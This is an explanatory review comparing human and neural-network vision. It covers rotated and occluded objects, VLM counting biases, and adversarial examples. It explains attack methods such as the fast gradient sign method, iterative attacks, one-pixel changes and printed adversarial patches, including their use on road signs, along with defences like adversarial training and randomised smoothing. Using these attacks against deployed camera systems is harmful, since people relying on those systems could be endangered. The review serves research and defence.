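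Every question had two answers, the correct name and a wrong one based on Noisy Student's predictions, so random guessing would be right half the time. The 24 observers first saw images for 40 milliseconds for half of them and 150 milliseconds for the rest, followed by a mask of coloured noise. They then answered the same questions again with no time limit, taking two seconds on average. Nobody saw the same object in more than one pose.

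| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

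When people had enough time, they recognised rotated objects as well as unrotated ones. Rotation lowered the vision-only networks' scores by about 30 points, even though one of them, SWAG, had learned from 3.6 billion images. Noisy Student was not among the five networks because the researchers had used it to choose the images.

Choosing images that one network got wrong could still have put similar networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues looked separately at the 51 rotated images that Noisy Student had got right. People got nearly all of them right, while SWAG got 82% and the five networks averaged 80%. On the other 45 images, the networks averaged 54%, barely better than guessing, while people did about as well as before.

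The selection therefore widened the gap but did not create it. If anything, the first 51 images should favour networks, because a similar network had already recognised them. The wrong answers may have put networks at a disadvantage, because they were names that a network had rated as plausible.

In earlier work, Noisy Student failed on about 14.5% of random poses, a much lower rate than the 45 out of 96 here. Weighting the poses it failed on and those it recognised to match the earlier rate suggests that the five networks would be right on about 76% of random poses, still well below people.

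When images were shown for 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the networks but made different mistakes. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, probably because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People had trouble with a jellyfish, which has roughly the same outline as a lampshade, but the networks recognised it. The researchers suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. This suggestion is based on selected examples, but the networks also agreed more with each other than with people, as measured by error consistency.

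It isn't clear what people do with the extra time. Feedback in the brain is one possibility, because accuracy had already risen by 19 points at 150 milliseconds, before people could usefully move their eyes. Or people may need longer to collect enough information from a difficult image. Either way, experiments that show images for a fifth of a second probably underestimate how well people cope with unusual poses.

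Gemini's result shows that a model can match people on this test, but not how it does so. Google published little about Gemini's training, and the objects came from a public website, so they may have been in its training data. Receiving the two possible names along with the image, as people did, may also have helped. On the 45 harder images, changing the wording of the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91%.

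The other vision-language models' scores varied widely. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, below chance, possibly because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations.

### Partly covered objects

An object can also look unfamiliar because something is in front of it. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds tested whether the colour of the covering matters. They covered about half of each of 80 ImageNet photographs with horizontal stripes. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene around it.

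Each of the 165 participants saw a striped photograph and then an uncovered one, for 150 milliseconds each, and decided whether both showed the same kind of object.

| Stripes | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| Object's colour | 87.1% |
| Scene's colour | 85.5% |

Stripes in the scene's colour impaired people's recognition slightly more than black stripes did, perhaps because they act as camouflage. King and colleagues also describe them as worse than stripes in the object's colour, but that difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

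Older convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with stripes in the scene's colour. Two of the three vision transformers resembled people in this respect, though the effect was small. King and colleagues suggest that familiar colours help convolutional networks classify the photograph. Another possible explanation is that black stripes disrupt the networks' early layers by creating strong edges that are rare in ordinary photographs.

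The networks in the experiment differed widely in how well they recognised covered objects. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, recognised 71 of the 80 photographs whatever the colour of the stripes, but ResNet-101 recognised only 18. The experiment can't show whether people or networks are better at recognising covered objects, because the networks chose among 1,000 labels while people only compared two photographs.

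Training on partly covered photographs helped most when the coverings were similar to those in the test. The researchers trained a small ResNet on photographs with square patches over them, then tested it on photographs with patches in colours taken from the image. Training with coloured patches raised its accuracy from 61.6% to 65.7%, while training with black patches raised it only to 62.3%. Similarly, training on one kind of noise did not prepare networks well for another.

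### Answers based on what is usual

Vision-language models can also fail on sharp images of very familiar things if someone has changed a detail. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered such images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. They then asked models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the stripes or legs.

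On average, the models counted correctly 17% of the time. Most of the wrong answers were the correct count for the normal version, such as three stripes for the altered logo. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the surroundings seem to make the usual answer more likely.

A model that says an altered Adidas logo has three stripes fails differently from one that mistakes a stretcher for a matchstick. It recognises the logo, but its answer about the stripes reflects what such logos normally look like. People also use what they know is usual, for example when they name a sink a few pixels wide because it is in a bathroom. But the extra stripe on the logo is plainly visible, and a person who counts will find four.

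Tests with ordinary photographs can't reveal this problem, because the usual answer is also correct. The models in the counting test date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do considerably better.

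## How can a change that people do not notice alter a network's answer?

An image classifier computes its scores from many thousands of pixel values. If someone changes each value slightly, so that every change pushes a score in the same direction, the effects can add up to a different answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Researchers agree on this but still disagree about why training leaves networks so sensitive.

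In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the photographs looked almost unchanged. The typical change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

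Random noise did much less harm than directed changes. In the team's tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier was still right about half the time. A directed change about one-sixteenth as large made it wrong every time.

### Finding the most damaging change

The perturbation budget, written as epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest change that an adversary may make. In the most common version it limits each value in the image separately. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change, the adversary's task is to make the classifier's loss $L$ as large as possible:

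$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every value } i$$

The loss is the quantity that training lowers. The altered image is an adversarial example if the classifier's answer is now wrong. This definition assumes that the change doesn't affect the true label, which is nearly always true when epsilon is small.

A common budget for adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 by 32 pixels, is 8/255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a standard network that was right on 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial changes within this budget reduced its accuracy to 0%.

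Trying every possible change would take far too long, but a simple approximation often works. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss near the image with a straight-line estimate:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes when value $i$ changes. Each term in the sum depends on only one value, so the adversary can maximise the terms one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full epsilon, and if it is negative, to lower it by epsilon:

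$$\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_i)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation computes all the rates at once, as it does in training, but the adversary adjusts the photograph instead of the weights.

The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate further from the original image, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses a stronger attack that repeats the method in small steps, recalculating the rates for the new image each time. If a value has moved by more than epsilon from the original, the attack brings it back to that limit.

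An adversary can also aim for a particular wrong label, as in the ostrich examples. This takes a somewhat larger change than causing just any error. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that the extra change needed was small, and smaller still for images with more pixels.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a cat. It multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds the results to get a score $s$, which it converts into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of a dog gets a score of −2.94, which converts to a 5% probability of "cat".

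Now change every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Values with a positive weight go up and values with a negative weight go down, so each change adds 0.01/255 to the score. Together they add

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The score rises to 2.96, and the probability of "cat" rises from 5% to 95%.

If the direction of each change is random instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. What remains is typically only

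$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

which moves the probability from 5% to about 5.07% or 4.93%. The directed change has 388 times the effect of the random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. Almost no random pattern comes close to the most damaging direction. This may be why Goodfellow and colleagues gained so little by adding random noise to training images. Without the noise, a network was wrong on 89.4% of adversarial examples, and with two kinds of noise it was wrong on 86.2% and 90.4%.

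Strong noise can make real networks less accurate, as in Ho-Phuoc's test on CIFAR-10, but the best network there still recognised most of the noisy photographs. A weaker but directed change made Salvatore and colleagues' network get every answer wrong.

Whether a larger number of pixels makes a classifier more vulnerable depends on its weights. Suppose a program enlarges an image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a block of 7 by 7 identical ones. A classifier that assigns each pixel in a block one forty-ninth of the original pixel's weight will give the enlarged image exactly the same score. An adversary can change 49 times as many pixels, but each change has one forty-ninth of the effect, so the classifier is no more vulnerable than before. A larger image makes a difference only if the classifier also responds to its finer detail.

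### Near-linear behaviour

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets among ordinary images, too rare to appear in a test set but close to almost every photograph. This would fit the idea that networks are extremely irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the simple weighted sum in the example.

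Many networks consist of weighted sums with a step between them that sets negative totals to zero. A very small change to the image leaves most totals on the same side of zero, so for such changes the network acts almost like a single weighted sum. Designers prefer such networks because they are easier to train.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument by showing that their one-step method works, which it could not do if the straight-line estimate were badly wrong. These are some of their results:

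| Classifier | Images | Epsilon | Wrong answers | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weighted sum per label | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is also nearly linear, because it keeps the largest of several weighted sums at each step. A radial basis function network is not nearly linear, because it gives a high score only to images close to a stored pattern. It still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence. But such networks are poor at recognising varied images, so they aren't a practical alternative.

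An epsilon of 0.25 is a visible change, but people can still read the digits because almost every pixel in MNIST is either black or white. The simplest classifier, in the first row, gave the most wrong answers, so a classifier does not have to be deep or complex to be fooled by adversarial examples.

The team also measured a network's scores as they increased the change in one direction. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong answers occur only in tiny pockets.

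But near-linearity cannot be the full explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples lie where the straight-line estimate fails, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity also explains how small effects add up, but not why the weights point in directions that mean nothing to people.

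### The geometry of high dimensions

In another explanation, an image with 150,528 values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which a classifier divides into one region per label. In high-dimensional spaces, most of a region can lie close to its edge. Only 2% of a line is within 1% of an end, but practically all of a 1,000-dimensional cube is within 1% of a face.

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have used this to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review one such theorem, by Shafahi and others. It applies to any classifier that assigns a label to less than half of all possible images. For a random image with that label, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or has an adversarial example within a distance $r$ is at least

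$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

Here $r$ is the straight-line distance, so changing each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ gives $r = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$. $U$ measures how tightly the images with that label cluster, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible images. With $U = 1$ and a change of 1/255 per value, the formula gives at least 37% for images of 32 by 32 pixels and over 99.99% for 224 by 224.

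But real photographs do not spread out like this, because nearly all possible images look like noise. If every value in photographs of cats stayed within half of its possible range, $U$ would be at least 2 to the power of 150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking real images to a range of sizes. As resolution rose, the share of the space that each category occupied fell exponentially, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. Adversarial examples still became easier to make in networks of several designs. High resolution therefore seems to make networks more vulnerable, but not for the reason the theorem gives. The researchers did not determine whether the cause lies in the images and their geometry or in the design of the networks.

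Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that does not assume evenly spread photographs. They consider all the images to which a network gives a certain label with a probability above 0.9. To sample these images, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident. Then they measure in how many directions the samples vary:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

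where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If the samples varied equally in ten directions and not at all in any others, $d$ would be 10.

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the measured dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. If the region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, almost any photograph of a dog has a point in that region nearby.

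Networks with smaller regions should therefore be harder to mislead, and the team found that pattern across 18 networks. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions, far more than real photographs have.

The sampling method probably accounts for part of the result. Random noise varies in every direction, and a sensitive network becomes confident after a very small adjustment to the noise, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they came from. The number of dimensions may therefore partly reflect a network's sensitivity rather than cause it.

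### Too little training data

A network might also be vulnerable because it has seen too few examples and learned accidental patterns in them. Ilyas and colleagues discuss two versions of this idea. In Tanay and Griffin's version, the boundary between two labels is tilted, so that it separates the training photographs correctly but passes very close to them in directions where the photographs never vary.

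In a mathematical model by Schmidt and colleagues, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn one that also withstands adversarial changes grows with the square root of the number of values in an image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, that square root is about 388.

Szegedy and colleagues found that changes made to mislead one network also misled networks trained on entirely different images. Accidental patterns in the training images are unlikely to explain this, because they should differ from one training set to another. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks, which should have removed the quirks of each, but the group still gave wrong answers on 91.1% of examples designed for it.

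These objections weaken Schmidt's model less than they weaken the idea of accidental patterns. A network may need more examples because it cannot use patterns that are predictive but easy to disturb. Ilyas and colleagues make this connection, and their experiments provide evidence that such patterns exist.

### Predictive features that people do not use

In their framework, a feature is any quantity $f(x)$ that a program can compute from an image $x$, such as how furry it looks. Suppose the label $y$ is $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst change within the budget.

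A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a faint pattern has an average value of 0.2 in photographs of cats and −0.2 in photographs of dogs, and a tiny change to an image can shift that value by 0.5. The pattern helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can move the average for cats to −0.3, which points to "dog". Training rewards a network for using this pattern as much as for using ears or tails, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

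Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist. They took a training photograph, for example of a dog, and chose another label, such as "cat". They altered the photograph slightly until a standard network labelled it a cat, then stored it under that label. To a person, it was still a photograph of a dog, now with the wrong label. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

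If adversarial changes were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful. These are its results on ordinary test photographs, with the results of normal training for comparison:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every photograph in a category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

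Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The accuracy in the last row is lower, but it is stronger evidence that networks use something people don't see. In the random version, the change might have added a faint trace of a visible cat to some of the photographs, and Goh's reply found that such traces can explain a small part of the accuracy. In the last version, all photographs of dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the dogs' visible shape would then label real dogs as cats and always be wrong, so it could get 43.7% right only by using something that people don't see.

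The new network may have partly copied the old one, since the old one determined the changes. But a copy would still fail on ordinary photographs unless the patterns it copied also occur in them.

In another experiment, the team built training images that contained mainly the features used by a network trained against adversarial examples. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When the team built the images from a standard network's features instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore depends on the training images as well as the training method.

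Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Those changes apparently exploited something closer to a defect. Still, even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a critical response, accepts that predictive features explain well why adversarial examples exist and why they work on more than one network.

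### Interference between features

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes its 1,000 label scores from only 512 numbers. Each label corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so some of the labels' directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

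Because features overlap, activating one slightly activates others. This does little harm in ordinary images, where only a few features are active at once. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. If one of them has a strength of 1, it adds 0.05 to "cat". An adversary who raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 1 to "cat", even though none of the 100 is related to cats. This would also explain why adversarial changes usually look like noise.

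Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. The more features a network stored, the more vulnerable it generally was to adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples made the networks store fewer features. The evidence from a full-sized ResNet-18 is indirect, because nobody can yet control superposition in such a network.

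Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to calculate which changes should do the most damage. In small artificial networks, a standard search found changes that closely matched the prediction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary. The single weighted sums that Goodfellow and colleagues tested are consistent with it not being necessary, because they were easy to mislead even with only ten labels and 784 inputs.

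Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists near-linearity, high-dimensional geometry and non-robust features among the proposed causes. They could all be partly right. Training could favour faint but predictive patterns, superposition could add unintended ones, and near-linear layers would let small changes to all of them add up. Of these, the predictive patterns have the most direct support on real photographs, because the result from the relabelled training sets would not be expected from high-dimensional geometry or a shortage of data.

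### Why one example can mislead several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, which researchers call transfer. An adversary may therefore be able to attack a network without access to it, by making the example on a similar one.

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network on the other. The smallest changes that misled the original network also misled the other networks on only 5% to 26% of images. The researchers then enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1.

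| Networks | Wrong answers on enlarged examples made for the other |
|---|---|
| Different designs, same training images | 96% to 98% |
| Different training images | 22% to 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The networks in one of the pairs with different training images had exactly the same design, yet the transfer rates between them were only 27% and 43%. Sharing training images mattered more than sharing a design, much as it did for ordinary errors on outlines in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues. But transfer between networks with no training images in common was still far above the effect of noise.

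The second network often gives the same wrong answer as the first. Goodfellow and colleagues made examples for a maxout network. When these also misled a classifier that uses a single weighted sum per label, the two agreed on the wrong digit in 84.6% of cases. The figure was 54.3% for the radial basis function network, which is much less linear. The researchers suggest that most networks come to resemble the same simple linear classifier because they learn from similar data.

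According to Ilyas and colleagues, the networks share a set of predictive but fragile features. When they compared five network designs, transferred examples most often misled those that learned the most from the relabelled photographs, as this explanation predicts. Stevinson and colleagues add that networks may arrange their features in similar ways. In their artificial networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more similar.

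### Confident labels for meaningless images

An adversary can also start without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, began with random images, altered them at random and kept the versions that raised a network's score for some label. A network trained on MNIST soon classified images that looked nothing like digits as particular digits, with a probability of 99.99%.

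ImageNet was harder. When the program altered pixels independently, the images looked like television static. AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but for 45 of the 1,000 labels the program found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. A second program produced regular patterns and reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of these patterns had some features of the object they were labeled as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned parts of objects without learning how they fit together. Removing some copies of a repeated part often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Some patterns also misled a second network.

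Goodfellow and colleagues showed that fooling a network doesn't always require a search. They gave a maxout network trained on MNIST 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, partly because softmax does not let a network reject every label. When they scored each digit separately, which does allow this, the figure was still 68%. A nearly linear network can give extreme scores to images far from those it was trained on, so high confidence is not evidence that an image resembles the training images.

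Training on images and text did not remove the problem. CLIP typically gives real photographs a similarity score of about 0.3 for a simple description. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted noise until it scored 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and it still looked like noise to a person. They could do the same for a phrase made of random letters.

### Single pixels and visible patches

An adversary can change a few pixels as much as possible instead of changing every value slightly. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) allowed only one pixel to change, but by any amount. They searched for this change using only the probabilities that a network returned, not its weights.

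Changing one pixel misled three networks in 22.6% to 35.2% of cases on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. The often-quoted figures of 64% to 73% come from another version of the test set, in which some images already had blur, rotation or damaged pixels. The limits on the search for a pixel also differed. On ImageNet, where one pixel is a much smaller part of the image, changing one misled AlexNet on 16.04% of photographs, with an average confidence in the wrong label of only 22.91%.

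Adding up many tiny effects cannot explain these results. In the worked example, changing one pixel could move the score by at most 0.03. The network probably fails on photographs where it was already close to another answer or was unusually sensitive to one spot. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network may be vulnerable to one kind of change but not the other.

A patch is a small area that an adversary can fill with any pattern. People can easily see it, but they don't mistake it for the object that the network reports. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, which the network VGG16 labelled correctly with 97% confidence. After they put a patch, printed as a sticker, on the table, the network labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence.

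The first adversarial changes to photographs were specific to each image, but the same patch works in many scenes and from different angles and distances, so its maker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture. A patch also survives printing and photographing, which could blur away a change of one brightness step. Patches and similar markings are therefore the more practical way to mislead a system that relies on a camera, for example by altering a road sign.

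## Can networks be made as hard to mislead as people?

Networks are not yet as hard to mislead as people. On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the best defended network correctly identifies about 74% of images when an adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A small test suggests that people would correctly identify about 90% of the same images. Adversarial changes can also affect people, but they usually bias people's answers only slightly, while an undefended network can switch to a wrong answer with high confidence.

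### How adversarial changes affect people

Backpropagation can calculate how a network's answer would change with each pixel, but nobody can calculate this for a person. Researchers therefore make adversarial examples for networks and test whether these also mislead people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by a mask. People chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". The team had altered the pictures to mislead ten convolutional networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blur towards the edges of human vision. They changed each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice.

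As a control, the team added the same change upside down, which clutters the picture just as much. The upside-down change altered the answers of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright change misled them in 57% to 89% of cases.

People made more mistakes with the upright change than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, probably from the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match.

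Some of this effect may come from the change hiding useful details. But in other trials, neither label was correct. For example, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an airplane that the team had altered towards "dog". Lost detail alone can't explain why, for all three pairs of labels, people more often chose the one that the team had altered the image towards.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes and gave people unlimited time. About 390 participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked in some trials which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they weren't simply picking the clearer picture.

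With a budget of 2 brightness steps, people chose the version that the change favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 16 steps, the figure was about 56%. This effect is real but small, and it concerns a question with no correct answer. People can find one version of an omelette slightly more catlike and still recognise it as an omelette. When they had to name the object, they made few mistakes even with a budget of 16 steps.

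A network that was not used to make the changes chose the favoured label 85.3% of the time at a budget of 2. This is the fairest comparison with the 52% for people, because the changes were designed for neither. It doesn't show how people would respond to changes designed for the human brain, which nobody knows how to make.

### Whether people can guess a network's labels

People might also share some of a network's reactions to the meaningless patterns that Nguyen and colleagues created. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 such patterns and asked which of two labels a computer had chosen for each. People were right 74% of the time. When the choice was among all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance.

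As Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, that last figure shows how many people did better than guessing, not how often they agreed with the network. The average person matched the network on only about five of the 48 patterns, and none of the 335 people who took the two versions of this test matched it on half. If everyone guessed at random, 45% of people would still seem to agree with the network by this measure.

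Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people recognise anything specific in the patterns. One pattern was a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano with over 99% confidence. People chose the network's label from four options 49.8% of the time when the other three were random. When the other three also fitted the visible pattern, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

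The researchers picked the competing labels by eye, so they could have made agreement as low as they liked by choosing more tempting ones. But the network had chosen its label from 1,000 that included the tempting ones. People also did no better than guessing on new patterns that looked like television static, although AlexNet and ResNet-18 labelled these confidently. People can see some of the features that a network responds to, such as a colour or a curve, but they rarely identify the same object from them.

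### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* expresses this as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $f_\theta$ is the network and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. In the inner part, the adversary searches for the most damaging change to each image. The outer part trains the network as usual, but on the altered images. In practice, a program alters each batch of photographs, often in ten small steps, and then adjusts the weights once. Faint patterns that the adversary can reverse do little to lower the loss, so the network has to rely on features that are harder to disturb.

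Each of the ten steps needs its own run of backpropagation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation. This training also needs far more data. Their best network learned from 300 million artificial images, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs.

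Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and the table gives averages.

| Photographs | Budget | Defended networks | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack | Points lost on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
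| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

For more than half of the CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design. Counting only exact matches gives a similar loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and a smaller loss of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but the undefended networks were trained with older methods, so the loss may be larger when compared with a well-trained network today.

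A defended network can also do worse than an ordinary one in bad weather. In *RobustBench*, a project that ranks defended networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that an ordinary network was right on 74.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks were right on 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the distortions of CIFAR-10 photographs, although Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite with their own distorted images. This defence could therefore make a system less safe where fog is more common than attacks.

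### Why many defences failed

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but a large share of them failed against attacks designed specifically for them. The usual attacks use how quickly the loss changes with each pixel to decide how to alter the image. A defence can make this information useless without removing the adversarial examples.

If a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect. The calculated rate of change is then zero, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. The defence seems to work, but an adversary who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the rates, or make the example on a similar network and rely on transfer. If the defence adds random noise instead, the adversary can average the rates over many runs.

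An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Testing a defence this way is difficult even for people who know they should. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that many recent defences failed even though their designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

Croce and colleagues therefore don't normally accept defences that give zero rates, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image. They test the rest with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and also accept results from adaptive attacks. Even for a sound defence, the measured accuracy depends on the attack. In a demonstration on 50 photographs, the same network classified 58% correctly under a simple attack and 52% under part of AutoAttack. Any such figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack, because a better attack could lower it.

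### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence avoids this uncertainty because it comes with a proof that no change to the image within a certain distance can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, one such defence, a program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the network on all of them. The most common label is the answer.

This works because the noise is much larger than the adversary's change. Two nearly identical images produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so any given label goes to a similar share of each image's copies. If "dog" is the most common label by a wide margin for copies of the original image, it must also be the most common for copies of every image close enough to it.

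Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how far the guarantee extends. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the winning label, where $p$ is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and $R$ is the straight-line distance between the two images. The program can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

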